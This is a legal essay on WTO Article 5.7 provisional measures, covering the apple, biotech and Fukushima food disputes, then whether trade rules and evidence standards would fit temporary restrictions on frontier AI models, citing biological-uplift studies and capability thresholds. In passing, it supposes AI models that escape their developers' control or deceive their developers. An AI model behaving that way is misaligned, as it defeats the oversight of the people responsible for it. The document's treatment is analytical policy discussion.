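The second meaning seems better. If a government had to drop its restriction after a fixed time, it might have to admit the fruit just because the science was difficult, even though it still had good reason to think the fruit was dangerous. It could not justify the restriction under Article 5.1 either, since nobody could produce an adequate risk assessment.

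But renewal should not be automatic. Article 5.7 imposes its duties "in such circumstances", meaning for as long as the evidence is insufficient. A government that has reviewed a measure once must therefore continue its research and review the measure again. At each review it should check whether all four conditions still hold, because a sign of risk that justified the restriction at the start may look much weaker ten years later.

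This is especially true when the research keeps finding nothing. Suppose that eight good studies have looked for the mold on the fruit and none has found it. Those results are evidence that the mold is rare or absent, even though the government might say that the question is still open because they don't prove the fruit safe. At some point the evidence will be enough for a risk assessment, and the restriction would then have to meet Article 5.1. Cases in which good research leaves the risk as hard to judge as it was at the beginning are probably less common than governments would claim.

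Some questions take a long time to answer. If trees show no symptoms until 15 years after infection, a panel should not blame the government for lacking the results of a planting trial after five years. But the government could find out in a few months whether the mold survives shipping, or whether washing removes it. If washing works, the government could replace its ban with a washing requirement long before the trial ends.

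A government that says no research could ever answer its question would probably fail the third condition, because under paragraph 679 it should be able to identify the steps it will take to improve the evidence, and by its own account there are none. Otherwise, a government could keep a restriction forever on the basis of a claim that nobody could test. The result may still seem unfair, because the least understood risks would get the least protection under Article 5.7. The government would do better to look for some part of the problem that research can address, such as how far the mold spreads or whether infected trees recover.

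A government also probably could not restart the reasonable period by withdrawing an overdue measure and reissuing it. The Appellate Body ties that period to the difficulty of obtaining the information, which reissuing the measure does not change.

### Checklist for a research and review plan

A government can avoid most of these problems by writing a short plan when it adopts the measure. The plan should cover the following points:

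- What the government does not know. The question should be narrow enough for a study to answer. "Do these varieties absorb different amounts of gas?" is much more useful than "Is American fruit safe?"
- How the answer would affect the risk assessment, and which results would lead the government to relax, change or end the measure.
- Who will do each piece of research, who will pay for it and when the results should arrive. Quick tests should come first, even if the government also needs a study that takes years.
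- What the government will ask for from exporters, other governments and international organizations. It should tell exporters exactly what is missing.
- When it will review the measure. The date should depend on when the results are likely to arrive, and the government should bring it forward if important findings come early.
- What it will consider at the review. It should ask whether the evidence is still insufficient, whether the original sign of risk still supports the measure and whether a milder measure would now be enough.
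- How it will record its work, including failed studies, unanswered requests and the reasons for any delay.

If the measure responds to an emergency, the first version of this plan may be only a page long. The government can add detail once it has time.

A plan that is going to fail usually shows warning signs. One is that all the studies start from the assumption that the measure is necessary, as they did in the codling moth dispute. Another is that no possible result would change the government's mind. The government may also be leaving all the research to exporters without telling them what it wants to know, or postponing its review until it can be certain.

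Long gaps in the record are perhaps the clearest warning sign. If nobody has asked for data or examined new findings for several years, the government will struggle to argue that it did its best. Starting again after another country complains will not help much. For example, the United States sent inspectors back to Patagonia in November 2013, nearly five years after their previous visit and ten months after the WTO set up the panel.

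## Who has to prove the conditions, and how food bans after Fukushima were tested

A panel that has heard all the evidence may still be unsure whether a government has met one of the four conditions. The result then depends on which side has the burden of proof, meaning which side must first show that the condition is or is not met. If that side fails to persuade the panel, it loses on that condition.

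The WTO's dispute rules have no express provision on who has to prove what, so the Appellate Body adopted the principle, shared by most legal systems, that whoever makes a claim or raises a defense has to prove it. The complaining government must first offer evidence and legal argument on every element of its claim. If its case would be strong enough to win without a reply, the defending government has to rebut it.

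### An exception or a right

Panels have disagreed about how this principle applies to Article 5.7. If the article is an exception to the duty to have sufficient evidence, it works as a defense, and the defending government must show that it met all four conditions. If the article grants a right, a government that uses it properly has broken no rule, and the complaining government must show that the defending government misused it. Because the conditions are cumulative, the complaining government can do this by showing that any one of them was not met.

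The text gives some support to both views. Article 2.2 requires sufficient scientific evidence "except as provided for" in Article 5.7, which makes Article 5.7 sound like an exception. But Article 5.7 uses the word "may" when it allows a Member to adopt a provisional measure, and that sounds like a right.

In the codling moth and fire blight disputes, Japan invoked Article 5.7 and had to prove that it applied. Japan did not appeal the panel's assignment of this burden in *Japan – Apples*, so the Appellate Body proceeded on that basis without ruling on it.

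The *EC – Biotech* panel took the opposite view in 2006. It called Article 5.7 a qualified right, or a right with conditions. It relied on an Appellate Body ruling about tariff preferences for developing countries, which put the burden on the complaining side when a provision grants a right rather than an exception. The panel also reasoned that Article 5.1 applies only where Article 5.7 does not, so a government that complains under Article 5.1 must make an initial case under both.

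This did little to help the European Communities (EC), because the panel presumed from the existing assessments that the evidence was sufficient. The EC then had to show why it was insufficient, much as it would have if Article 5.7 were an exception. Vecchione's *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* concludes that the panel recognized a right that operates in practice as an exception.

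In the dispute over its restrictions on Japanese food, Korea argued that because Article 5.7 grants a right, Japan had the burden of proof. Japan had made no claim under Article 5.7, so Korea said the panel had to presume that Korea's measures met all four conditions. The 2018 WTO panel report rejected this argument because it would let a defending government escape several duties just by calling its measure provisional. To prevent this, every complaining government would have to raise Article 5.7 at the outset and spend time disproving a defense that might never come up.

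The panel placed the burden on Korea because Korea asserted that the evidence was insufficient. The *US – Animals* panel had reasoned the same way three years earlier. On this approach, a government that asserts a fact has to prove it whether Article 5.7 is called an "exception" or a "right", so the choice of label matters less than it seems.

The panel's reasoning is a good answer to Korea, but it does not show that the biotech panel was wrong. The complaining governments in that case had made a claim under Article 5.1 and could expect the EC to invoke Article 5.7 in response.

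A better reason for placing the burden on the defending government is that it usually has the proof. The third and fourth conditions concern what its own officials did after they adopted the measure. An exporting country can hardly prove that they never commissioned a study or never discussed the results, but the officials can easily produce the study and the minutes of the discussion if these exist. This reason is weaker for the first condition, because scientists in either country can find out what research exists.

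Korea appealed the ruling on the burden of proof, but the Appellate Body left the question open. The biotech panel's approach has not gained wide acceptance, so a government that adopts a provisional measure should expect to have to prove all four conditions.

### Proving that evidence is lacking

Vecchione thinks the burden of proof puts a cautious government in an almost impossible position. Panels look to science for proof, and the form of science they recognize most readily is an adequate risk assessment. A government that relies on Article 5.7 says no such assessment is possible, so it has to present evidence that the evidence is insufficient. If the other side already has a finished assessment, the government can answer it only with doubts. Vecchione noted in 2012 that no government had yet won a WTO case by invoking the precautionary principle.

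Her criticism fits the biotech dispute, in which even Greece's objection about wild plants could not overcome the presumption. But the problem is generally less hopeless than she suggests. The government has to show that a particular assessment cannot be done, which it can do one step at a time. It does not have to prove that no useful evidence exists anywhere.

Someone assessing the fruit that might carry a tree-killing mold would need to know whether the mold lives on the fruit, survives shipping and can then reach a tree. The government could search the literature, ask specialists what they know, and report that nobody has tested survival during shipping. That report would be ordinary evidence about the state of research, and the exporting country could respond by producing a study or explaining how an assessor could manage without one.

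The 2008 ruling in the hormones dispute also made the task easier by rejecting the "critical mass" test. Vecchione regards this as the first real opening for precaution in WTO law. The ruling is a poor guide to who carries the burden, however, because the EC was the complaining party, challenging American and Canadian sanctions, but unusually also had to defend its own ban.

In practice, the scientists the panel consults often affect the outcome more than the burden of proof does. If they agree that a risk assessment is possible, as they did about fire blight, the panel is unlikely to remain in doubt.

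### Korea's tests and bans

Korea began restricting Japanese food within days of the nuclear accident at Fukushima on 11 March 2011. It soon tested samples from every Japanese consignment for caesium and iodine, two of the radioactive substances that had escaped. Before the accident, Korea allowed general food to contain up to 370 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). On 1 April 2012 it cut the limit for Japanese food to 100, the level Japan adopted at that time, and in September 2013 it applied the same limit to food from everywhere. The international guideline was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram.

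Japan challenged the import bans on fish and a second round of tests, but not these limits or the routine caesium tests. If a sample contained more than 0.5 becquerels of caesium or iodine per kilogram, the importer had to have the food tested for at least strontium and plutonium as well. For caesium, that threshold was one two-hundredth of the limit.

Neither government knew of anyone who had completed the second round. One coffee exporter had looked for a private laboratory to do it and found none. A Korean government laboratory was willing, but the work would have been slow and expensive, so for a seller of fresh food the requirement could be almost as bad as a ban.

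Korea had adopted its measures in stages over more than two years, so the panel examined each one separately:

| Measure | Date | Evidence insufficient? | Based on pertinent information? | Sought more information? | Reviewed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round of tests for food other than fishery and livestock products | 1 May 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bans on Alaska pollock from Fukushima and Pacific cod from five prefectures | May to November 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
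| Ban on all fishery products from eight prefectures, which Japan challenged for 28 products | 9 September 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Second round of tests for fishery and livestock products | 9 September 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |

### How the panel applied the first condition

The panel looked at the evidence that existed when Korea adopted each measure. In the spring of 2011, regulators did not know which radioactive substances had escaped or how much of each. The panel therefore accepted that the evidence was insufficient when Korea imposed its first testing requirements. It added that evidence is not always insufficient in an emergency, because a risk assessment may already exist for a familiar danger.

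The position had changed by 2012. Japan based its own restrictions on cod and pollock on an assessment by its Food Safety Commission and on measurements of the fish. Korea said it had relied on Japan's conclusions. This helped Korea with the second condition but damaged its case on the first, because relying on Japan's work made it difficult to say that nobody could assess the risk.

Korea adopted the September 2013 measures in response to the newly reported leaks. It listed nine things that nobody knew well enough, including how much radioactive material had leaked, how much remained in the reactors and how much lay in the seabed. The panel asked whether any of these gaps made it impossible to assess the risk from eating the food.

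The experts said it did not, because scientists could measure the radioactivity in the fish directly. One of them, Dr. Skuterud, pointed out that the later leaks were much smaller than the original release, so uncertainty about them mattered less. Korea also raised doubts about the effects of low doses of radiation. The panel answered that the international body on radiation protection already allows for those doubts by assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The assessors in the hormones dispute had used a similarly cautious assumption.

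The panel's answer is persuasive for fish already caught but less complete for fish caught next year, because testing today's samples can't show what the reactor will release later. The panel relied on frequent monitoring to reveal any large new leak.

The Appellate Body was less willing to rely on measurements alone in Japan's discrimination claim. According to the WTO appeal report of 2019, the panel should have considered conditions in Japan that could contaminate food in future, even if they had not yet affected the products. That ruling concerned Article 2.3, not Article 5.7. But the definition of a risk assessment for food also refers to the *potential* for harm, so a future panel might have to look more closely at the risk of further leaks.

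### Why Korea failed on review

The panel applied the third condition leniently. Korea showed that Japan had answered specific requests in August and December 2011, that officials from both countries had met in a working group in June 2012, and that Japan had supplied more material by September 2014. At most of the other meetings Korea listed, Korean officials had explained their measures to Japanese visitors. The panel still found that Korea had sought additional information, and it did not examine how each request would improve the risk assessment.

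Korea did much worse on the fourth condition. In February 2014 it drew up a plan to review its measures within 14 to 18 weeks. It told the panel that it had completed every step except the final report, and it did not explain why the report was missing.

In September 2014, Korea had also announced a committee of outside experts to study the Japanese material. This committee carried out most of the later activity in Korea's records. But Korea told the panel that the committee did not represent the government, received no government money and had worked without the government's participation, so the panel concluded that its work could not count as the government's own review. The committee had also suspended its work in June 2015, after Japan requested consultations at the WTO. The panel did not accept the dispute as an excuse, because a dispute does not suspend the duty to review.

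A government can have independent experts conduct a review, which may make the result more credible. But it needs to receive their findings and decide what to do about the measure, and Korea could not show that it had made such a decision.

The testing requirements of May 2011 met the other three conditions, so in the panel's view they lost the protection of Article 5.7 only because Korea had not finished reviewing them. A review might have changed the bans on cod and pollock. Korea had modeled these bans on Japan's own restrictions, but kept them even as Japan lifted its restrictions between October 2012 and February 2015, when caesium levels fell and stayed low.

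### Why the findings have no legal effect

In April 2019 the Appellate Body declared the panel's findings on Article 5.7 "moot and of no legal effect" because, in its view, the panel had no authority to apply the four conditions in this dispute. It did not say that the panel had misunderstood the conditions.

A panel may rule on the complaining government's claims and the responding government's defenses. If the governments cite a treaty provision only to help interpret another one, the panel may not decide whether a measure complies with the cited provision.

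Japan had made no claim under Article 5.7. It also had not claimed that Korea lacked sufficient scientific evidence under Article 2.2 or a risk assessment under Article 5.1. These are the two duties from which Article 5.7 can release a government, so Korea did not need the article as a defense. Japan mainly argued that Korea's measures discriminated against Japanese food and restricted trade more than necessary. Korea cited Article 5.7 as context and argued that the lack of evidence made Japan's claims harder to prove. At the end of the panel's second meeting with the parties, Korea said the panel could not make findings on the article.

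The panel's mistake is understandable. Korea had also asked it to presume that the measures complied with Article 5.7, and a panel would naturally check that before relying on it. But the Appellate Body's distinction makes sense, because Korea could argue that Japan lacked proof without having to show that its own measures met the four conditions.

The burden of proof on this argument helped Korea, because Japan had to show that a milder measure would protect Koreans equally well. Japan proposed testing for caesium alone and calculated that people would then receive at most 0.94 millisieverts of radiation a year from food, just under Korea's limit of 1. The panel accepted this, but the Appellate Body reversed the finding. Ishikawa writes in *Fukushima Revisited* that the Appellate Body thought the panel had given too little weight to the parts of Korea's level of protection that were not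 expressed as a number. He believes the Appellate Body misread the panel, which had treated those parts as included in the numerical limit.

The Appellate Body also reversed the finding of discrimination, and Korea kept its bans. *Are Korea's Import Bans on Japanese Foods Based on Scientific Principles?* (2019), a commentary on the case, criticizes this result because nobody had settled whether the bans had a scientific basis. This was partly because Japan had left out claims under the provisions on scientific evidence. Kawase, a Japanese trade expert whom the commentary cites, had considered that a well-balanced policy decision, and it looked like a mistake only in hindsight.

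Another panel may adopt this panel's reasoning on Article 5.7 if it finds it persuasive, but nobody can any longer cite it as a ruling that Korea broke the article's conditions. The Appellate Body's own summary of the law in the 2019 report still stands.

### China's ban on Japanese seafood

The same questions arose again in 2023, when China banned Japanese aquatic products. It imposed the ban on 24 August, the day the operator of the Fukushima plant began releasing treated water into the Pacific. The operator had been using water to cool the plant's melted fuel and storing it in more than 1,000 tanks after treatment, which removes most radioactive substances but cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

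A week later, China notified the WTO of the ban as an emergency measure, citing the danger of radioactive contamination. It said the water contained many radioactive substances besides tritium. Japan replied on 4 September that their concentrations were negligible and that nuclear plants elsewhere, including one in China, released more tritium. It could also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had concluded in July that the planned release would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

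Ishikawa expects that China would invoke Article 5.7 if Japan brought a case, but would struggle to meet the first condition. The release was planned, the operator publishes monitoring data, and China can test fish at the border. In the spring of 2011, by contrast, nobody knew what had escaped. Calling the release an emergency would not help China much either, since governments had been able to study the plan before the release began.

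The second condition might be easier to meet, at least for some products. The water is known to contain radioactive substances, which is some sign of a possible risk, even if the IAEA's conclusion weakens it. China would still have to explain why this supported a ban on seafood from the whole of Japan. It also could not copy Japan's own restrictions, as Korea did in 2011, because Japan considered the release safe.

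Even if Japan won, China might not open its market. Ishikawa points out that China could then carry out a risk assessment and defend the ban under Article 5.1. Scientists generally assume that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and a food assessment only has to evaluate the potential for harm. He therefore thinks that traces of radioactive material in the fish would probably be enough to justify the ban, and that Japan might have to bring a second case and might lose it.

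This seems too favorable to China. The results of an assessment must reasonably support the measure, and traces in fish caught near the plant would not obviously support a ban on fish from the other end of Japan. But Ishikawa is right that Article 5.7 would be only the first part of the dispute.

In September 2024, China and Japan announced that China would join wider monitoring under the IAEA, including by taking its own samples, and would then resume imports in stages. The samples showed nothing abnormal, and in June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from all but ten of Japan's 47 prefectures, subject to registration and testing. Up to that point, China had largely done what the third and fourth conditions require, which is to research and review. It had identified information it wanted, obtained it and relaxed the ban in response, although it could probably have begun sampling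 sooner.

In November 2025, Japanese media reported that China was stopping imports of Japanese seafood again. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had just angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan. China's foreign ministry said that Japan had not provided technical documents it had promised. It also said that public anger over the remarks left no market for the seafood.

Missing documents might justify a provisional measure if they concerned a real question about contamination, but anger about Taiwan could not, because it is not information about a health risk. China would also find it harder than in 2023 to argue that the evidence was insufficient, since its own sampling had added to it. If China relied on Article 5.7, it would have to explain what had changed since June.

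### Who would decide such a case today

Japan could still ask the WTO for a panel. The Appellate Body still lacks the three members it needs to hear an appeal, so what happened after the panel's report would depend on the parties.

As a result, Hart and Murrill (2021) explain in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, WTO Members cannot adopt a panel's report if the losing side appeals, unless both parties agree to treat the report as final. Without an adopted report, the WTO cannot supervise compliance or authorize the winning government to retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

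To avoid this problem among themselves, the European Union and several other Members set up an interim arrangement in 2020 under which arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body. China took part from the beginning and Japan joined in 2023, so either could appeal a dispute about seafood to arbitrators, whose award would bind both countries. The United States has not joined, and in a dispute with a government outside the arrangement, the two sides would need their own agreement about appeals.

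This makes it less likely that anyone will soon settle who has to prove the conditions of Article 5.7. Arbitrators could rule on the question, but their award would bind only the parties to that case. Panels can also keep following the Appellate Body's old reports, although Hart and Murrill note that the United States objects to treating them as binding precedent. If a government lost because a panel gave it the burden of proof, it could appeal on that ground and, if no other arrangement applied, keep its measure in place while the appeal went unheard.

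## Which trade rules would cover a restriction on frontier AI

The WTO disputes over Article 5.7 all concerned food, animals or plants. If a government temporarily halted the release or import of frontier AI models, other WTO rules would apply, and their evidence requirements are quite different.

### Why the SPS Agreement does not cover AI models

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers only the risks listed in its Annex A, which come from pests, diseases, or harmful substances and organisms in food, drink or feed. A model that helps criminals break into a bank's computers poses none of these risks, and neither does a model that its developers can no longer control.

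The *EC – Biotech* panel read this list broadly. Niu (2007), in the law journal SCRIPTed article *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, notes that the panel brought the risks of genetically modified organisms within Annex A. Niu cites the legal scholar Jacqueline Peel, who thought this extended the agreement into new areas. Frontier AI would be harder to fit within the list than a modified crop, which is a living thing that can spread through a field or enter food.

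Among restrictions on frontier AI, one on a model that could help someone make a pathogen comes closest to being covered, because Annex A of the SPS Agreement lists disease-causing organisms. Suppose a government bans a foreign model because a terrorist might use it to design a virus that spreads from person to person. For human health, Annex A covers disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed, diseases carried by animals, plants or their products, and pests. A laboratory virus that people catch from each other does not fit any of these descriptions well.

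The government would have a better argument if it feared a virus that attacks cattle or wheat. Annex A covers the protection of animals and plants from the "entry, establishment or spread" of disease-causing organisms, whether or not they are in food. But the model does not carry the virus. Someone would have to decide to make the virus, obtain the materials, produce it and release it. If such an indirect link were enough, a ban on a microbiology textbook would also be an SPS measure.

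The definition of a risk assessment also suggests that the SPS Agreement does not cover restrictions on frontier AI. Comparing how likely a pest or disease is to enter or spread under different SPS measures makes sense for inspections and quarantine, but not for a terrorist's plans. A restriction on frontier AI would probably also address several dangers, most of them unrelated to animals or plants. It would therefore almost certainly fall outside the agreement, although no dispute has tested this.

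### Is a model a good or a service?

The rules that apply instead depend partly on how the model reaches its users. A robot with a model inside it is a good. A company that runs a model on servers abroad and sends users its answers appears to be supplying a service. A model that people download and run themselves is harder to classify.

Ko, a trade official, points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (2026) that AI has features of both goods and services and keeps changing, while the WTO's product rules are designed for tangible goods that stay the same. Sekine likewise finds in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (2024) that the European Union's AI Act is hard to evaluate under WTO agreements because those agreements are not suited to governing AI.

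A government may have to defend one restriction under both sets of rules. Shang and Du's *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* discusses trade sanctions against other countries' uses of AI and finds that import or export restrictions might at first sight breach the duties of equal treatment, the ban on quantitative restrictions on goods, and any promises the government has made about access to its services market. The outcome of a dispute would then depend on whether the government could justify the restriction.

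### What evidence the other rules require

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement) applies to technical regulations for goods, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or related production methods. A rule that robots may be sold only if their models refuse to help with weapons would probably qualify. A flat import ban might not, because it does not specify any characteristic the product must have.

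A ban on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is a borderline case, because it concerns how developers make the models. The Appellate Body has required a sufficient link between a production method and the product's characteristics. The government would therefore have to show that training with more computing power changes what a model can do.

Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. Health, safety and national security are legitimate objectives. When a government assesses the risks, it should consider "available scientific and technical information", among other things. It does not need sufficient scientific evidence or a formal risk assessment, so it can act on incomplete evidence without an exemption like Article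 5.7. But an exporting country could argue that a milder rule, such as a safety test before release, would work as well as a ban.

If an import ban on goods is not a technical regulation, it would normally breach the GATT's rule against quantitative restrictions. The government could then invoke GATT Article XX(b), which allows measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. This exception does not mention scientific evidence, but the government would have to show that there is a danger to life or health and that its measure is necessary. The exception would not help a government whose main concern was fraud.

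Marceau and Trachtman (2014), in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation*, observe that WTO adjudicators seem to have read important parts of the SPS and TBT Agreements into Article XX. The case law on scientific evidence might therefore indirectly influence a dispute about AI, but it does not follow that a panel could apply the four conditions of Article 5.7 to that dispute.

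Services come under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS). Its rules on market access and on equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers apply only in sectors where a government has made commitments. In those sectors, the government may not impose certain quotas, including limits on a service's total output. A footnote exempts limits on inputs from the ban on output limits, so a cap on the computing power used for training might be easier to defend than a cap on the service itself.

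If a restriction breaches a commitment, GATS Article XIV allows measures necessary to protect life or health or to maintain public order. A government can rely on the public order exception only if there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. That exception covers more kinds of harm than the health exception, but it seems to require stronger evidence than Article 5.7, which requires only some sign of a possible risk.

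### The security exceptions

The GATT and GATS also each contain a security exception. GATS Article XIV *bis* lets a government take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war, other emergencies in international relations, and supplying the military. In *Security exceptions under the GATS*, Hrynkiv and Delimatsis (2020) describe this as a broad exception that gives governments wide discretion.

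The exception does not set a standard of scientific evidence, which makes it attractive to a government that cannot yet measure the danger. But it applies only in the situations it lists. A government that bans a rival's model during a military crisis has a plausible case. It is harder to see how a domestic company's unexpectedly dangerous model would create an emergency in international relations. The exception also lists nuclear materials, but it has no equivalent category for AI.

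### Nothing quite like the duties to research and review

None of these provisions requires a government to look for better evidence after it acts. The closest thing to a duty to review is Article 2.3 of the TBT Agreement, which bars a government from keeping a technical regulation if the circumstances behind it no longer exist, or if a less restrictive rule could now deal with them. This could force a government to relax an AI rule once a reliable safety test became available. But the government would not have to help develop the test, and the article sets no period for review.

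The health and public order exceptions work similarly, because a measure that was necessary at first may stop being necessary. In practice, the government might not have to reconsider the measure until another country complained. Under the GATS security exception, the government must inform the other Members as fully as possible when it takes certain security measures and when it ends them, but it does not have to explain what it has learned in between.

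Article XII of the GATS allows a government to restrict trade in services during a balance-of-payments crisis, when it is running short of the foreign currency it needs to pay for imports. These restrictions must be temporary, and the government must phase them out as the situation improves and consult the other Members periodically. The general exceptions in Article XIV contain no comparable duties.

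### How governments have raised AI rules at the WTO

Most of the discussion has taken place in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. Members must notify it of draft technical regulations that may significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard. In an emergency, a government can wait to notify the others until it adopts the rule, much as it can under the SPS Agreement. A government temporarily restricting AI goods would probably use this faster procedure.

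The European Union notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. China responded in March 2022 by raising a specific trade concern, which is a way to question another Member's rule in committee without starting a dispute. China thought the definition of an AI system was too broad and objected to giving regulators access to source code. The EU replied that the definition had to leave room for future technology and that regulators would need to give reasons before they could see the code. China later also questioned the testing procedures and the size of the penalties.

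By a rough count, Members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised about 50 trade concerns by June 2025. Digital products here include drones and connected devices as well as AI. The committee's minutes contain little detailed technical debate, and governments settle many concerns privately. China's complaint was mainly about definitions, source code and enforcement, so it offers little guidance on how much evidence of danger a government would need for a ban.

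AI has stayed on the committee's agenda. In October 2025, the committee prepared for discussions on emerging technologies the following month, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025). The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution adopted in May, suggests that the WTO could be the right place for multilateral talks on AI and trade. It names the TBT Agreement and the GATS, but not the SPS Agreement, among the agreements that already support AI development and adoption.

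*China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng 2026) reports that China took its objections to the two EU proposals to the WTO in May. According to the Third World Network, China also told the WTO's services council that the cybersecurity proposal was arbitrary because it relied on "non-technical risks" to target 18 sectors. A government could expect a similar complaint if it restricted AI models because of their country of origin, without evidence that the models themselves were dangerous.

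### The case for Article 5.7 as a general model

A government restricting AI could still choose to follow the conditions of Article 5.7. Niu proposed this in 2007 for environmental and health risks outside the WTO's jurisdiction. Many treaties refer to precaution, but Niu observes that none sets legal conditions for using it. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It does not specify how much information a government needs before it acts, or what it must do afterwards.

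Other writers had suggested longer lists of requirements, including one with ten elements and another with eight. In 2000, the European Commission proposed a framework with five general principles, such as proportionality and an examination of costs and benefits. Niu prefers Article 5.7 because it is simpler and because WTO Members have already accepted it and have experience using it. Niu also thinks its provisional character suits precaution. The government can make a measure permanent if research confirms the danger. The measure ends if research shows there was no danger, and stays in force temporarily if the research is inconclusive.

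The best argument for the proposal is that other people can check whether a government has met the conditions, which is harder to do with a general promise to be cautious about AI. A government would have to explain why it cannot yet assess the risk, produce the information it is acting on, and show what research it has started and when it will reconsider. In the codling moth case, the panel could see that Japan had not done the right research without deciding how dangerous the moths were.

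Niu's other arguments are weaker. Marceau and Trachtman explain that governments had to join nearly all the WTO agreements together. Their acceptance of Article 5.7 therefore does not show that they would want the same rule for other risks. Their experience with Article 5.7 has largely been of failing to meet its conditions, although this at least shows that a measure nobody is reviewing can fail those conditions.

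### The case against borrowing it

Outside trade law, Niu would replace "insufficient scientific evidence" with "scientific uncertainty", and says the difference between them is not essential to the proposal. The Appellate Body had already rejected this substitution in *Japan – Apples*. The change would undermine the model because some uncertainty about AI will always remain, which would let a government meet the first condition forever. Anyone who borrows the test should keep the original wording.

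But the original wording has another problem, which is that it depends on Annex A's definition of a risk assessment. Under that definition, a food regulator has to evaluate the potential for harm from, say, a toxin in milk, but Annex A has no definition for an AI model that might be misused or escape its developers' control. A government would have to write one first, and if that definition required too much certainty, the evidence would always be insufficient.

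People may also disagree about which risks an assessment should cover. Winickoff and colleagues, whom Niu cites, argue that evidence is insufficient if it ignores the risks a community cares about. Niu replies that governments could then easily dismiss inconvenient evidence as inconclusive. Both points apply to AI. An assessment of cyberattacks does not show whether a model could deceive its developers, but a government should have to name the unanswered question before using it to justify a restriction.

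A regulator can often learn about the next shipment of apples by testing the current one, but a developer may change an AI model while the regulator is still studying it, so the findings may not apply to the version people are using. This would make frequent reviews more important, but also harder to do well. An import ban also offers less protection against AI than against a plant disease, since someone abroad could use the banned model to attack computers in the country that imposed the ban.

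The conditions of Article 5.7 work partly because exporting countries have a reason to enforce them, as the United States did for its apple growers. If a government mainly restricts its own AI companies, foreign governments may have no reason to complain. The restricting government would then need to give a court or another independent body the power to examine its research and end a restriction that no longer meets the conditions.

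## Whether evidence on frontier AI risk meets the first two conditions

To apply the first condition of Article 5.7 to AI by analogy, a government has to ask whether the evidence allows an adequate assessment of a specific danger. Disagreement among experts does not by itself make the evidence insufficient. The government has to consider each danger separately because some are much easier to study than others. Biological misuse, for example, is easier to test for than loss of human control.

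### What researchers know about biological misuse

One fear is that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

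The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped a little. Of the people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. People with the models also tended to get further into each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

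So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Newer models could make a real attempt easier, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Anthropic tests its newer models against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but cannot be sure that it has, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests.

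In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that matching the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

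Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgment, but he wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the tests on Mythos 5.1, also agrees that the model was probably below the higher threshold. It criticizes Anthropic for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts and for not having an outside organization check the result. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of zero.

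Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic and its critics were all able to reach a conclusion about the higher threshold, and they agreed. The evidence therefore seems sufficient for a qualitative assessment of what today's models make possible. If it is, a restriction on those models would fail the first condition.

The danger may still be large. An assessment finding that a model could help a novice make a known weapon might support a lasting restriction under an AI counterpart of Article 5.1.

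But the assessment will soon be out of date. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. A new release does not by itself make the earlier evidence insufficient. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology, and such a small advance would not have satisfied the Appellate Body in 2008.

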